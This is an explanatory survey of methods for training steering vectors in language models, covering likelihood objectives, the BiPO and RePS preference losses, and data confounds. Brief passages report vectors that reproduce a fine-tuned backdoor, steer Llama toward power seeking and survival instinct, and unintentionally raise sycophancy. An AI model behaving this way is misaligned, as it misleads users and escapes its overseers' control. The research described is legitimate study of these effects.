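Likelihood training is older than averaging activations as a way to steer language models. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, trained vectors for the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Subramani (2026), in *Harnessing the Latent Space*, says this work introduced the term "steering vector" and traces the idea to 2019 experiments on LSTMs, the recurrent networks common before transformers.

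The 2022 experiments aimed to find vectors that would each make the model write one particular sentence word for word, a different goal from concept steering. Subramani, Suresh and Peters took 256 sentences of up to 128 words from films, books, news and Wikipedia. For each sentence, they started from a random vector of 768 numbers and used gradient descent to maximise the sentence's likelihood. They then gave the model only the vector and a start token, and had it choose the most probable next token at each step.

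They measured success by BLEU, which scores overlapping word sequences and reaches 100 for an exact copy. The results depended heavily on where they added the vector:

| Where the vector goes | At every token | At the first token only |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding, before the first layer | 33.99 | |
| Layer 6 of 12, after attention | 100.0 | 99.80 |
| Layer 7 of 12, after the feed-forward part | 100.0 | 99.25 |
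| Just before the output logits | 6.72 | |

Adding $v$ at the output fails because it changes the logits by the same amount at every position. The model's last operation multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$ to get the logits, so adding $v$ just before this gives $W(h + v) = Wh + Wv$. The extra $Wv$ can make "Golden" more probable everywhere, but it can't favour "Golden" at one position and "Gate" at the next. When $v$ is added in the middle of the model, later layers can combine it with the words written so far, so its effect on the logits can change from one position to the next.

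Training was also reliable. For 63 of 64 sentences from books, vectors trained from all eight random starts reproduced the sentence perfectly. The vectors for each sentence differed but lay close together, and their average also reproduced the sentence almost perfectly, with a BLEU score of 99.4.

A vector of 768 numbers takes up more storage than a typical 128-word sentence, so it might just memorise the words. Subramani and colleagues tested this with shuffled sentences and strings of random tokens. The model reproduced real sentences best, then shuffled ones, then random strings, so the vectors must rely partly on what the model has learned about English. They can also memorise some sequences without relying on it. Subramani reports that in the 2019 experiments, an LSTM could reproduce random sequences of up to 28 tokens almost perfectly from such vectors.

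Subramani and colleagues moved towards concept steering by averaging trained vectors. They trained a vector for each of 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant-style reviews from Yelp, averaged each set, and subtracted one average from the other. To change the sentiment of a new sentence, they trained a vector for it and added a multiple of the difference. A multiple of 1 left "the desserts were very bland" unchanged, while 1.5 changed "bland" to "tasty". In the other direction, "the taste is excellent!" became repetitive text about bitter taste at 1.5 and "the taste is unpleasant" at 2.

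This worked about as well as several models built for changing sentiment, though methods borrowed from machine translation did much better. Subramani calls the technique DiffMean, which is also a common name for difference-in-means, a different method that averages activations rather than trained vectors. Later work skips the averaging and trains one vector on many responses at once, as in the objective above.

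### Uses outside concept steering

The language-modelling objective needs only examples of the desired output, so it can work where that output has no natural opposite, such as when making a base model behave like a chatbot. A base model has learned to continue internet text but has not been trained as an assistant, and it often goes on to write the user's next message itself.

The LessWrong post *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* tries to fix this with vectors alone. It trains one or three vectors per layer on conversations from Tulu 3, a public dataset for training assistants, and leaves the weights of Qwen3-4B-Base frozen. With 1,250 training conversations and the vectors multiplied by 1.5, the model typically managed six to eight exchanges before it began writing the user's messages itself. On a small test of 25 tasks, graded by another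 language model, the base model with the best vectors came close to the official chat version. The steered model's main weakness was failing to end its messages.

That weakness may come from computing the loss on the user's messages as well as the assistant's. The author suspects that the vectors used much of their limited capacity to predict users. More data made the problem worse. The post's title also overstates its result. The experiment shows that the base model can act as an assistant without changes to its weights, but the vectors were still trained on a dataset made for post-training.

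Speech recognition is a more practical use. In *SALSA*, Yegorova, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) adapt models that transcribe audio. They argue that averaging activations is poorly suited to this task because paired recordings are scarce, voices vary in many irrelevant ways, and a transcript has to match its recording exactly. A correctly transcribed recording also has no obvious opposite. So they train one vector for each layer of the speech encoder, the part that processes the audio, to maximise the likelihood of the correct transcripts.

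The reported error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words (or Chinese characters) divided by the length of the correct transcript. With 2,000 training examples, the Qwen2-Audio model's error rate on one set of children's speech fell from 28.6% to 15.8%. On one set of conversations that mix Mandarin and English, it fell from 88.5% to 47.0%.

The gains were not consistent. On another set of children's speech, vectors fitted to 500 examples lowered the error rate from 30.5% without vectors to 24.9%, but vectors fitted to 2,000 examples raised it to 38.7%. Yegorova and colleagues suggest that overfitting or inconsistent speakers may have caused the increase. For a second model, Granite-Speech, the vectors barely changed the results on the mixed conversations.

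### How a vector compares with a change to the weights

Likelihood training of a steering vector uses the same loss as ordinary fine-tuning but trains only the vector. If fine-tuning changes a weight matrix by $\Delta W$, the layer's output changes by $\Delta W z$, where $z$ is the layer's input at that token. This change differs from token to token, while a steering vector always adds the same $v$. A vector can therefore replace a weight change to the extent that $\Delta W z$ is similar across tokens.

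In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) make this precise for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small corrections to the weight matrices. They multiply the correction by a strength $s$ and compute how fast the residual stream changes as $s$ increases from zero. This rate depends on the prompt, so they average it over many prompts, which gives the best single vector in the least-squares sense. They bound two sources of error. One comes from treating the change as linear in $s$, and its bound grows with $s^2$. The other depends on how much the rate of change varies between prompts.

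In some cases the prompts hardly seem to matter. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied models that generalise surprisingly broadly from narrow fine-tuning in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They found that in many published examples, LoRA had in effect learned to add a constant vector that steers the model towards a general concept. Vectors trained from scratch produced the same broad effects, even for a backdoor, where the model should behave differently only when a trigger appears in the prompt. The vector is present with or without the trigger, so the frozen layers must make the behaviour depend on it. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) extends this approach to models fine-tuned to write insecure code or to play a word game.

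Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use a similar first-order comparison in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* to decide where to intervene. A shift before a layer's feed-forward part can't reproduce every change to that part's weights, and a shift directly after it misses changes in attention. They recommend intervening on the full residual stream at the end of the layer, where most steering vectors are added. On average, their trained interventions came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning. But many of these interventions vary with the input, so this result doesn't show what a fixed vector can achieve.

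### What one added vector can't express

Work on mathematical reasoning gives a better idea of the limits of fixed vectors. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trains vectors by reinforcement learning on maths problems and reports gains similar to those of full fine-tuning for nearly all models and datasets. Where the vectors fell short, LoRA usually matched full fine-tuning.

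Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, trained vectors to imitate a second model, the teacher. When the teacher was a version of the same model improved by reinforcement learning, one vector per layer recovered over 85% of the improvement on most tasks. The vectors did much worse, and sometimes failed completely, with teachers trained in other ways, whose outputs differed more from the original model's.

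They also found that a vector works poorly near the output, which matches the GPT-2 results. The late layers lack a way to make a constant vector affect each token differently. A weak training signal was not the cause, since the gradients there were as large as in the lower layers. When Cai and colleagues let the strength of the vector depend on the token, performance improved at all four of the late layers they tried. Adding the same number of parameters without this dependence did not help as much.

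Teaching a model something new with a vector is also hard. Meral and colleagues fine-tuned an image model to learn the faces of six invented people, then trained vectors to reproduce the result. The vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness, while a LoRA with the same number of parameters recovered 81% to 91%. Images made with the vectors had the person's general look but showed someone else, and images of a toy cat didn't reproduce its painted face. Reinforcement learning mostly improves things a model can already do, and the same kind of vector had recovered at least 90% of its gains on image models.

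The pattern is similar in speech recognition. Yegorova and colleagues saw dramatic gains from 200 examples of Russian, which both the speech encoder and the language model had been trained on. The gains were modest for Twi, a Ghanaian language that neither had been trained on. The researchers also had little Twi data to train with, which may explain part of the difference.

One possible explanation, which *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* adopts as a working assumption, is that a vector can only amplify features the model already has. Read strictly, this is hard to reconcile with the vectors that made an LSTM recite random tokens. A vector can evidently carry some new information, but making a face look right from every angle takes more of it than reproducing one fixed sequence.

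This limit should matter less for concept steering as AxBench tests it. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from descriptions of features that sparse autoencoders found in the Gemma models, so the models probably already represent most of these concepts.

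## The case for training on preferred and rejected responses

Likelihood training gives up the contrast between two sets of texts, so anything unusual that the target responses share can end up in the vector. Preference objectives restore the contrast and apply it to the model's outputs, using pairs that each contain a target response and a neutral or opposite response to the same prompt.

### When the model contradicts its own answer

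Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, adopted an objective that uses preferred and rejected responses because they found a problem with contrastive activation addition. That method reads the activation at the letter of a multiple-choice answer, on the assumption that it represents the behaviour the letter stands for. Cao and colleagues tested this by adding the steering vector and letting the model continue after the letter. The continuation often contradicted the answer the letter stood for, especially when that answer was unethical.

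In one of their examples, the user has found gold worth billions and asks whether to claim it secretly (answer A) or tell the authorities. The researchers appended "(A)" and added the wealth-seeking vector, but Llama 2 7B Chat still advised against claiming the gold in secret and recommended honesty. If the activation at "A" was already leading towards that advice, it is a poor example of wealth seeking.

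Panickssery and colleagues had reported that the model typically justified the appended letter. That is consistent with the mismatch Cao and colleagues observed if the mismatch arises mainly where the model's safety training opposes the answer. Cao and colleagues don't report how often it happened for wealth seeking, so it is unclear how large the problem is there. Their complaint is also more about using a single letter than about averaging, since a researcher can average over full written answers instead.

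### The BiPO loss

Their alternative is bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO). It adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for fine-tuning a model's weights on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. For a prompt $x$ with target response $y^+$ and opposite response $y^-$, BiPO minimises

$$L(v) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(d\beta\left[r_{dv}(y^+) - r_{dv}(y^-)\right]\right)\right]$$

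$$r_{dv}(y) = \log p_{dv}(y \mid x) - \log p_0(y \mid x)$$

Here $p_{dv}$ is the model's probability with $dv$ added to the residual stream, and $p_0$ is its probability without steering. The parts of the loss work as follows:

- $r_{dv}(y)$ is the change in a response's log-likelihood that the vector causes. The unsteered model serves as the reference model. It is the same network with the vector removed, so there is no second model to store.
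- The difference $r_{dv}(y^+) - r_{dv}(y^-)$ is positive if the vector helps the target more than the opposite response.
- $\beta$ sets how large this difference has to be before the loss becomes small. Cao and colleagues used 0.1.
- $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$ is the logistic function. The loss $-\log \sigma(u)$ is 0.69 at $u = 0$, approaches zero when $u$ is large and positive, and is close to $-u$ when $u$ is large and negative.
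- $d$ is a random sign, drawn for each batch. When it is −1, training subtracts the vector and rewards a preference for the opposite response.

The subtraction solves the problem of the cheerful exclamations when both responses in a pair open with the same one. The exclamation's tokens then have the same log-likelihood in both responses, whatever $v$ is, so these terms cancel exactly. Differences between the two responses don't cancel, so if only the target responses are cheerful, training will still produce a vector that makes the model more cheerful.

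The random sign $d = \pm 1$, which should make the vector work in both directions, has no effect on the first training step. Let $g$ be the gradient of $\log p_v(y^+ \mid x) - \log p_v(y^- \mid x)$ at $v = 0$. Adding $dv$ for a short vector $v$ changes this difference by about $d\,v \cdot g$. The loss multiplies the change by $d\beta$, which gives $\beta\,v \cdot g$ for either sign because $d^2 = 1$. The sign starts to matter only when the vector is long enough that adding it and subtracting it no longer have equal and opposite effects.

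### BiPO against averaging

Cao and colleagues trained vectors at layer 15 of Llama 2 7B Chat for four personas: power seeking, wealth seeking, survival instinct, and willingness to become less helpful, harmless and honest. Each training set had 307 to 642 questions with full written answers. They compared BiPO with contrastive activation addition and with a version of averaging that uses written answers instead of letters. GPT-4 rated new free-form answers from 1 to 4 for how strongly they showed the persona.

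BiPO gave a wider range of control than either averaging method for all four personas. For power seeking, the average rating was 1.67 without steering, 2.38 with the vector added and 1.20 with it subtracted. When the prompt asked whether the model would like to be President of the United States, the unsteered output was that it did not aspire to the role, and the output with a steering factor of 2 was that it definitely would. The effect was much smaller for the persona that accepts becoming less helpful, harmless and honest, where adding the vector raised the rating from 1.50 to 1.62.

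Averaging over written answers avoids the problem with the letters but still did worse than BiPO, so the mismatch is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The grading may also be a factor, because GPT-4's instructions included example answers from the same datasets that supplied the training pairs, which could favour a vector trained to reproduce such answers.

On TruthfulQA, the steered model has to pick the one correct answer from a list, so the comparison doesn't depend on a judge model. The benchmark has 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Cao and colleagues trained on 327 of them and tested on 409. BiPO improved accuracy by about 15 percentage points, and contrastive activation addition improved it by about 3.

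Cao and colleagues also added the power-seeking and wealth-seeking vectors together. The power-seeking rating rose from 2.38 to 2.67 and the wealth-seeking rating from 1.89 to 2.30. They describe this as synergy. Adding the vectors might also have acted like a larger steering factor, because the two personas are related and the sum of two similar vectors is longer than either.

These results come from a model released in 2023, and later comparisons are less favourable to BiPO. *YaPO* (2026), which proposes a sparse preference-trained vector as an improvement on BiPO, tested several methods on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy with contrastive activation addition often collapsed at steering factors above 0.5, while BiPO tolerated larger ones. The vectors' lengths could explain some of this difference. BiPO's accuracy also fluctuated during training, so the result depends on when training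 stops.

On AxBench, difference-in-means beat BiPO in three of the four Gemma-2 set-ups. At layer 10 of the two-billion-parameter model, for example, difference-in-means had an overall steering score of 0.297, compared with 0.199 for BiPO.

### Why the reference model might limit steering

In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu and colleagues hypothesise that BiPO scores low because its comparison with the reference model keeps the likelihood of improbable responses near its original value, which would prevent drastic changes like the one in *Golden Gate Claude*. AxBench's target responses are often texts that the unsteered model would almost never write. For example, one answers a question about fixed assets in finance by comparing the assets to protein structures.

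The formula suggests how this could happen. The reference likelihoods don't depend on $v$, so for each pair they only add a constant to the score inside $\sigma$, but this constant affects when the updates to $v$ become small. The derivative of $-\log \sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$, which approaches zero as $u$ grows. In BiPO, $u$ measures improvement over the unsteered model, and it can be large while the target response is still very improbable.

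Suppose that the pelican question has a 40-token target response that mentions the bridge and a 20-token neutral response that does not. These invented log-likelihoods describe the model before training and with a partly trained vector:

| Response | Unsteered | Steered | Steered, per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, 40 tokens | −120 | −90 | −2.25 |
| Neutral, 20 tokens | −20 | −30 | −1.5 |

The vector has raised the target's log-likelihood by 30 and lowered the neutral response's by 10. With $d = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, BiPO's score is 0.1 × (30 + 10) = 4. The loss is 0.018, and the gradient's weight has fallen from 0.5 at the start to 0.018, so training on this pair has almost stopped. Yet the steered model still assigns a higher probability to the neutral response, both in total and per token.

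This supports the hypothesis but doesn't prove it. If training stopped early with a vector that pointed the right way but was too short, a larger steering factor would compensate. Wu and colleagues tried factors up to 10 for BiPO, and its scores were still low. With a smaller $\beta$, the gradient would also fade later.

### RePS

The replacement that Wu and colleagues propose is reference-free preference steering (RePS). It builds on simple preference optimisation (SimPO), a fine-tuning method that has no reference model and scores each response by its average log-likelihood per token. Every extra token lowers the total log-likelihood, so without this normalisation a long response would be at a disadvantage. The main part of RePS is

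$$\Delta^+ = \frac{\beta^+}{|y^+|}\log p_{\alpha v}(y^+ \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y^-|}\log p_{\alpha v}(y^- \mid x)$$

$$\beta^+ = \max\left(\log p_0(y^- \mid x) - \log p_0(y^+ \mid x),\; 1\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, and $y^-$ is now a neutral response. The scaling term $\beta^+$ gives the target more weight when the unsteered model assigns it a low probability. RePS still uses the unsteered model, but only to set this weight.

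The steering factor $\alpha$ varies during training. For Gemma-2, Wu and colleagues draw it at random from ten values between 2 and 20, a technique they call factor sampling. Without it, scores varied much more across training settings.

A second part trains the vector for suppressing the concept. Instead of subtracting $v$, it removes the vector's direction from the residual stream:

$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{\max(h \cdot v,\, 0)}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

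With $v = (0, 3)$, RePS changes an activation of (2, 1.5) to (2, 0) and leaves (2, −1) unchanged, because it removes only as much of the concept as the activation contains. BiPO subtracts the same vector from every activation, whether or not the concept is present.

With the direction removed, the model should favour the neutral response:

$$\Delta^- = \frac{\beta^-}{|y^-|}\log p_{\text{null}}(y^- \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y^+|}\log p_{\text{null}}(y^+ \mid x)$$

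Here $p_{\text{null}}$ is the model's probability after the removal, and $\beta^-$ is the same scaling term with the two responses swapped. The total loss for a pair is $-\log \sigma(\Delta^+) - \log \sigma(\Delta^-)$.

### The RePS loss for one pair

For the pelican pair, the scaling term is $\beta^+$ = −20 − (−120) = 100. Wu and colleagues print the same formula in the main text and the appendix, and in both it uses total log-likelihoods, although the terms it multiplies are averages per token. Treating the vector as having no effect at the start of training, the calculation is

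$$\Delta^+ = 100 \times (-3) - (-1) = -299$$

This gives a loss of about 299. With the partly trained vector, $\Delta^+$ is 100 × (−2.25) + 1.5 = −223.5, so the loss is about 223.5. The gradient's weight is still almost exactly 1, so training continues at the point where BiPO had nearly stopped.

The suppression part matters much less here because the model already favours the neutral response. The scaling term $\beta^-$ takes its minimum value of 1. If removing the direction leaves the unsteered likelihoods unchanged, then $\Delta^-$ = −1 + 3 = 2 and the loss is 0.13.

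The large scaling term also removes most of the contrast. Each token of the target has a weight of 100/40 = 2.5, and each token of the neutral response 1/20 = 0.05. A cheerful exclamation at the start of both responses would therefore keep 98% of its weight instead of cancelling. For pairs like this one, RePS as printed is close to the language-modelling objective with extra weight on improbable responses. If $\beta^+$ used per-token averages, it would be 2, and the neutral response would have much more influence.

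Some of the findings fit this calculation. Wu and colleagues found that, for the same concept, RePS and the language-modelling objective gave vectors that had high cosine similarity and raised and lowered the probabilities of similar words. But the language-modelling vectors were better at detecting concepts, while the RePS vectors had higher overall steering scores on AxBench. Wu and colleagues leave open why the RePS vectors scored higher.

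The higher scores also don't show that removing the reference model helped, because RePS differs from BiPO in its length normalisation, scaling term, suppression method and factor sampling as well.

It is also unclear how much the suppression part contributes. Wu and colleagues tried training without it and rejected the idea after tests on a development set of three concepts. Bao and colleagues kept only the first part because they wanted to add concepts, not suppress them. Their scores on AxBench were close to those of full RePS, but they also trained the steering factor along with the vector, so the comparison isn't exact. They call this shortened objective "SimPO", although SimPO itself has no scaling term that applies to only one of the two responses.

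### BiPO on Gemini

Turner and Kurzeja tested BiPO at Google DeepMind on two successive versions of Gemini 1.5, in a study they published in 2025. Contrastive activation addition had worked well on Gemini 1.0, but early tests suggested that it did not carry over to 1.5. They therefore trained BiPO vectors on 256 TruthfulQA questions to favour the correct multiple-choice answer over an incorrect one. They compared the vectors with LoRA fine-tuning and with a prompt containing the same 256 questions and their answers:

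| Method | Accuracy on Gemini 1.5v1 | Accuracy on Gemini 1.5v2 |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 74.6% | 75% |
| 256 examples in the prompt | 78.8% | 95% |
| BiPO vector | about 91% | 92.6% |
| LoRA | about 92% | at least 95% |

The vector looked promising on the first version. A single training step on a single question improved accuracy by more than 10 points, and a judge model comparing free-form answers preferred the steered model's answer 56.6% of the time.

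Most of these advantages disappeared with the second version. Training on one question no longer gave a reliable gain, and the vector made free-form answers slightly worse. The researchers confirmed this decline by rating pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. The prompt with examples now did better than the vector, and the project ended. Turner described the result as "largely negative".

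Wu and colleagues cite this study as evidence that BiPO is less effective on large production models. The multiple-choice results don't really support that reading, because the vector improved accuracy by 17.6 points on the second version, slightly more than on the first. The difference was that the second version learned far more from examples in its prompt. The gap between 92.6% and 95% is also small for a validation set of 256 questions, where sampling error alone is about 1.5 points on each figure. Processing a prompt with 256 examples also takes much more computation than adding a vector.

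In the same study, the vector seemed to improve results on HaluEval, a test of whether a model can recognise made-up answers, raising the score on one part from 25% to 56%. The researchers later discovered that the labels were reversed. If each question had two possible answers, the true score fell from 75% to 44%.

They also came to distrust TruthfulQA, because a vector could have learned simple patterns in the benchmark's multiple-choice answers without making the model more truthful. The same concern applies to Cao and colleagues' TruthfulQA results.

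In a further test, BiPO and ordinary DPO had similar effects on benchmark scores, so Turner and Kurzeja recommend the simpler DPO. The similar scores fit the calculation above, in which the random sign makes no difference while the vector is short.

### BiPO in human trials

BiPO can work on larger models than the ones Cao and colleagues used. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) applied it to Llama 3.1 70B in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They studied how people respond to a chatbot that seeks a relationship with them, for example by showing emotion or claiming personal experiences. The vector let them vary this behaviour in small steps.

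Language models wrote the training pairs, each containing one relationship-seeking response and one relationship-avoiding response. Some pairs came from longer conversations, so that the vector would keep working after the first exchange. The training set had 15,896 examples, many times more than Cao and colleagues used for a persona.

Kirk and colleagues trained vectors at several layers of two Llama models. They chose the vector at layer 31 of the larger model because it best balanced a strong effect with coherent text. In a trial with 297 people, ratings of relationship seeking rose steadily with the steering factor, and ratings of coherence showed no significant linear trend.

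They also compared the vector with prompts that asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for different levels of the behaviour. Raising the steering factor by 1 increased relationship seeking by 2.39 points on a 10-point scale. The equivalent change in the prompt increased it by 0.78 points for GPT-4o and 1.83 for Claude. Because the prompts went to different models, the comparison doesn't show how well prompting would have controlled Llama.

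Steering was also harder for users to override than prompting. When simulated users asked for a different style partway through a conversation, the steered model's score moved by less than 0.25 points, while the prompted models' scores dropped by 3.9 to 4.5 points.

In the main experiment, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the model every weekday for four weeks, each at one of five factors between −1 and 1. People found the model most engaging and became most attached to it at a factor of 0.5. Comparing only the two extremes would have missed this peak.

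This is good evidence that BiPO can give fine control over a large model. Kirk and colleagues didn't try averaging or likelihood training, so it doesn't show that BiPO gives finer control than either. The result also doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues' hypothesis about drastic steering, because making a chatbot sound warmer takes a much smaller change than making it bring up proteins in an answer about finance.

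The vector also changed the model's sycophancy, which the researchers had not set out to do. The average sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at a factor of −1.5 to 88.6% at a factor of 1.5. Friendly responses probably agree with the user more often than distant ones do, and a preference objective does not distinguish the difference the researcher wanted from the other differences within a pair.

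## What data each method needs

A steering vector can pick up any feature that recurs in its training texts, whether or not the researcher wants it. The three methods use different texts, so they are open to different mistakes:

| Method | One record | Negatives needed? | Must they be matched? | Gradients needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging (difference-in-means) | One text, labelled as with or without the concept | Yes | No, but it helps | No |
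| Likelihood training | A prompt and a target response | No | Does not apply | Yes |
| Preference training | A prompt, a target response, and a neutral or opposite response | Yes | Yes, to the same prompt | Yes |

A negative is any text without the concept. Averaging needs negatives to cancel out the features that texts with the concept share with other text. Likelihood training can work without them because tokens to which the model already assigns high probability barely change the vector.

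The choice of negatives also affects what the vector represents. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) considers isolating the topic of sports by contrasting sports articles with articles on all other topics or on a single other topic. It takes the second option, with 5,000 articles on sports and 5,000 on business. The difference between the average activations for these two sets would point away from business as well as towards sports, so it might steer an answer about a football club away from the club's finances.

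Negatives can come from a related dataset or the full dataset instead of examples that show the opposite of the concept. Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), cited in the Gemini study from Google DeepMind, shifted sentiment more strongly by subtracting the mean activation of a related dataset than by subtracting the mean for undesired completions. Venhoff and colleagues subtracted the mean of their full dataset to get a backtracking vector, and they call this a common heuristic for cases without matched examples.

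### How AxBench builds its training data

In AxBench, Wu and colleagues provide 144 training examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. They build them as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini assigns the concept to one of three genres: text, code or maths.
2. The researchers draw 72 instructions of that genre from a pool of 1,000 per genre. The pool comes from public datasets of general requests, Python puzzles and school maths problems.
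3. GPT-4o-mini answers each instruction and works the concept into the answer. These are the target responses.
4. For the neutral responses, the researchers draw 72 other instructions from all three genres, with 70% from text and 15% each from code and maths. The model they plan to steer answers these without any added guidance.

Every concept uses the same 72 neutral responses, which reduces the cost of generating data. That cost is too small to be a reason to choose one method over another. Wu and colleagues report less than $0.00006 per example, the price of 100 output tokens from GPT-4o-mini at the time, and a total of about $0.008 per concept, or roughly $4 for 500 concepts.

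AxBench's test of concept detection includes texts, written by GPT-4o-mini, that use a word related to the concept in an unrelated sense. For a concept about bridges, one such text might discuss the card game. The training data don't deliberately include such texts, so training does less to make a vector separate the two senses.

### Why RePS needed new neutral responses

AxBench's dataset works for averaging, which uses both halves, and for likelihood training, which uses only the target responses. It doesn't work for preference training, because the responses in the two halves answer different instructions, so no prompt has two responses to compare.

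To train RePS, Wu and colleagues therefore had the steered model answer the 72 instructions that had target responses in its normal way. This gave them 72 matched pairs per concept, so RePS learns from twice as many responses as the language-modelling objective does in the same comparison.

Matching is easy in this setting because a neutral response does not depend on the concept. A researcher could generate one for each of the 3,000 training instructions and reuse these responses for any number of concepts. Matching is much harder with text or speech that people produced, since nobody has recorded the same speaker giving a second answer.

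### What an unmatched average picks up

Suppose that some feature other than the concept, such as being about code, shifts the activation by a vector $u$ wherever it occurs. If the feature occurs in a fraction $p_+$ of the texts with the concept and $p_-$ of the texts without it, the difference-in-means vector contains

$$(p_+ - p_-)\,u$$

The feature cancels only if it is equally common in both sets. This assumes that features add up independently, which is a simplification, but it gives a rough idea of what AxBench's unmatched data put into a vector:

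| Unwanted feature | Weight for a text concept | Weight for a code concept |
|---|---|---|
| Text instruction | 1 − 0.70 = 0.30 | 0 − 0.70 = −0.70 |
| Code instruction | 0 − 0.15 = −0.15 | 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 |
| Maths instruction | 0 − 0.15 = −0.15 | 0 − 0.15 = −0.15 |
| Response by GPT-4o-mini | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

A vector for a code concept should therefore contain most of the difference between code and ordinary text. Authorship is even more confounded with the concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote every response with the concept and none of the responses without it, so nothing in the data separates the concept from GPT-4o-mini's style. These weights follow from how Wu and colleagues built the data and aren't measurements. They also count each text equally, whereas AxBench averages over tokens, which gives longer texts more influence.

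Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of topic directly in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They took ten AxBench concepts, sorted the instructions into five topic groups, and built two training sets of equal size for each concept. One set kept the natural mix of topics, and the other took about 90% of its examples from a single group.

With the skewed set, the overall steering score of a mean-based vector fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The vector's cosine similarity to the topic direction was 0.849, so it mostly represented the topic. Removing that direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583, which is strong evidence that the topic caused the drop. The skew was deliberately extreme, though, and the drop should be smaller with ordinary datasets.

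For the mean-based vector in this test, Xenos and colleagues subtracted the average over all their concept classes instead of the usual mean of one neutral set. Because GPT-4o-mini wrote the target responses for every concept in AxBench, this subtraction could largely remove its writing style from the vector. They report that this kind of centring improves on the standard difference in means, but they don't test whether removing the style explains the improvement.

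The full method also discards directions in which the activations for other concepts vary more than those for the target concept. With the skewed data and no topic labels, it scored 0.543. A researcher who has no matched negatives can therefore use other concepts' texts as extra negatives.

The source of the texts can cause similar problems. *Steering Without Breaking* reports an attempt to make a model write more formal reviews, using formality features learned from news articles and government proceedings. The steered model repeated "president of the Senate" instead of writing formally. The model was a diffusion language model, which fills in a text over several passes rather than from left to right, but the failure came from the data.

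The unwanted feature can be the answer itself. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines vectors meant to improve a model's reasoning about whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. One way to build such a vector is to contrast examples the model gets right with examples it gets wrong. If nearly all the examples it gets wrong are contradictions, the two sets also differ in their correct labels, and the vector may just push the model towards one label. Balancing both sets by label might prevent this. Computing the vector with principal components instead of averaging did not help.

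Features that differ between the sets only by chance are a separate problem. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) split the activations of Llama 3.1 8B into features and kept only those that differed most between the two sets. They measured success as the increase in the share of answers showing the behaviour. For difference-in-means vectors, the best of four filter settings improved on the unfiltered vector for five of six behaviours. Filtering raised this increase from 16% to 26% for sycophancy but lowered it from 34% to 32% for refusal.

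With 50 test prompts per behaviour, a difference of 10 points is only five answers, and reporting the best of four settings favours the filter. Zhao and colleagues' second experiment is better evidence. They gradually put the discarded features back, and success generally declined. But their filter wouldn't remove a confound like the skewed topic, because it keeps whatever differs most between the two sets.

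### Habits of whoever wrote the target responses

Likelihood training doesn't use the neutral responses, so their mix of genres cannot affect the vector. But the vector can pick up the style of the target responses. When GPT-4o-mini writes the targets for a Gemma model, the tokens to which Gemma assigns the lowest probability include both the concept's vocabulary and phrases that GPT-4o-mini often uses, and both get large weights in the gradient. This is an inference from the gradient formula, and AxBench has no experiment that measures how much of a vector reflects style.

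Errors in the targets would also get large weights. In AxBench's appendix, Wu and colleagues print a sample answer about why people choose private schools that opens by promising ways to reduce air pollution. If a target response began like this, those words would be among the least probable in the training set. The same mistake would have little effect on an average over 72 texts.

There is indirect evidence that authorship can show up as a direction in activation space. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) deliberately computes a vector from a model's own activations to those for reference texts, then adds it during fine-tuning so that the reference texts are less foreign to the model. A concept vector built from another model's writing could contain the same kind of shift, though this evidence doesn't show how much the shift affects steering.

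The instructions can also cause problems for trained vectors. In their RePS paper, Wu and colleagues found that steering scores on AxBench differed considerably between text, code and maths concepts, and they suspected that the training instructions were the cause. A vector for a maths concept is trained on school maths problems but tested on general requests from AlpacaEval. For the Gemma-3 models, they therefore drew all training instructions from the text pool. As a result, the data behind the Gemma-2 and Gemma-3 scores differs in how it was built as well as in response length.

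### What a matched pair removes

Averaging and preference training use matched pairs differently. In averaging, the mean of the differences within pairs equals the difference between the two sets' means, so shuffling the pairs would not change the vector. Matching helps because it puts the same prompts in both sets, which makes each topic equally frequent in both. Preference training compares two responses to the same prompt at every step, so shuffling the pairs would destroy the comparison.

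Using the same prompts on both sides also reduces noise. Suppose that, along some direction, differences between prompts contribute a variance of 9 to the activations and everything else contributes 1. With 72 texts on each side, the difference in means has a variance of 2 × 10/72, or about 0.28, if the prompts are unmatched. Matching them cancels the prompts' contribution and reduces the variance to 2 × 1/72, or about 0.03. In this invented example, unmatched data would need ten times as many texts for the same precision.

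*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) makes the same recommendation in general terms, noting that matched alternatives to one input reduce confusion with the input's content. *SwordBench* (2026) provides some experimental support from image models, finding that results settled with the fewest examples when the data were paired.

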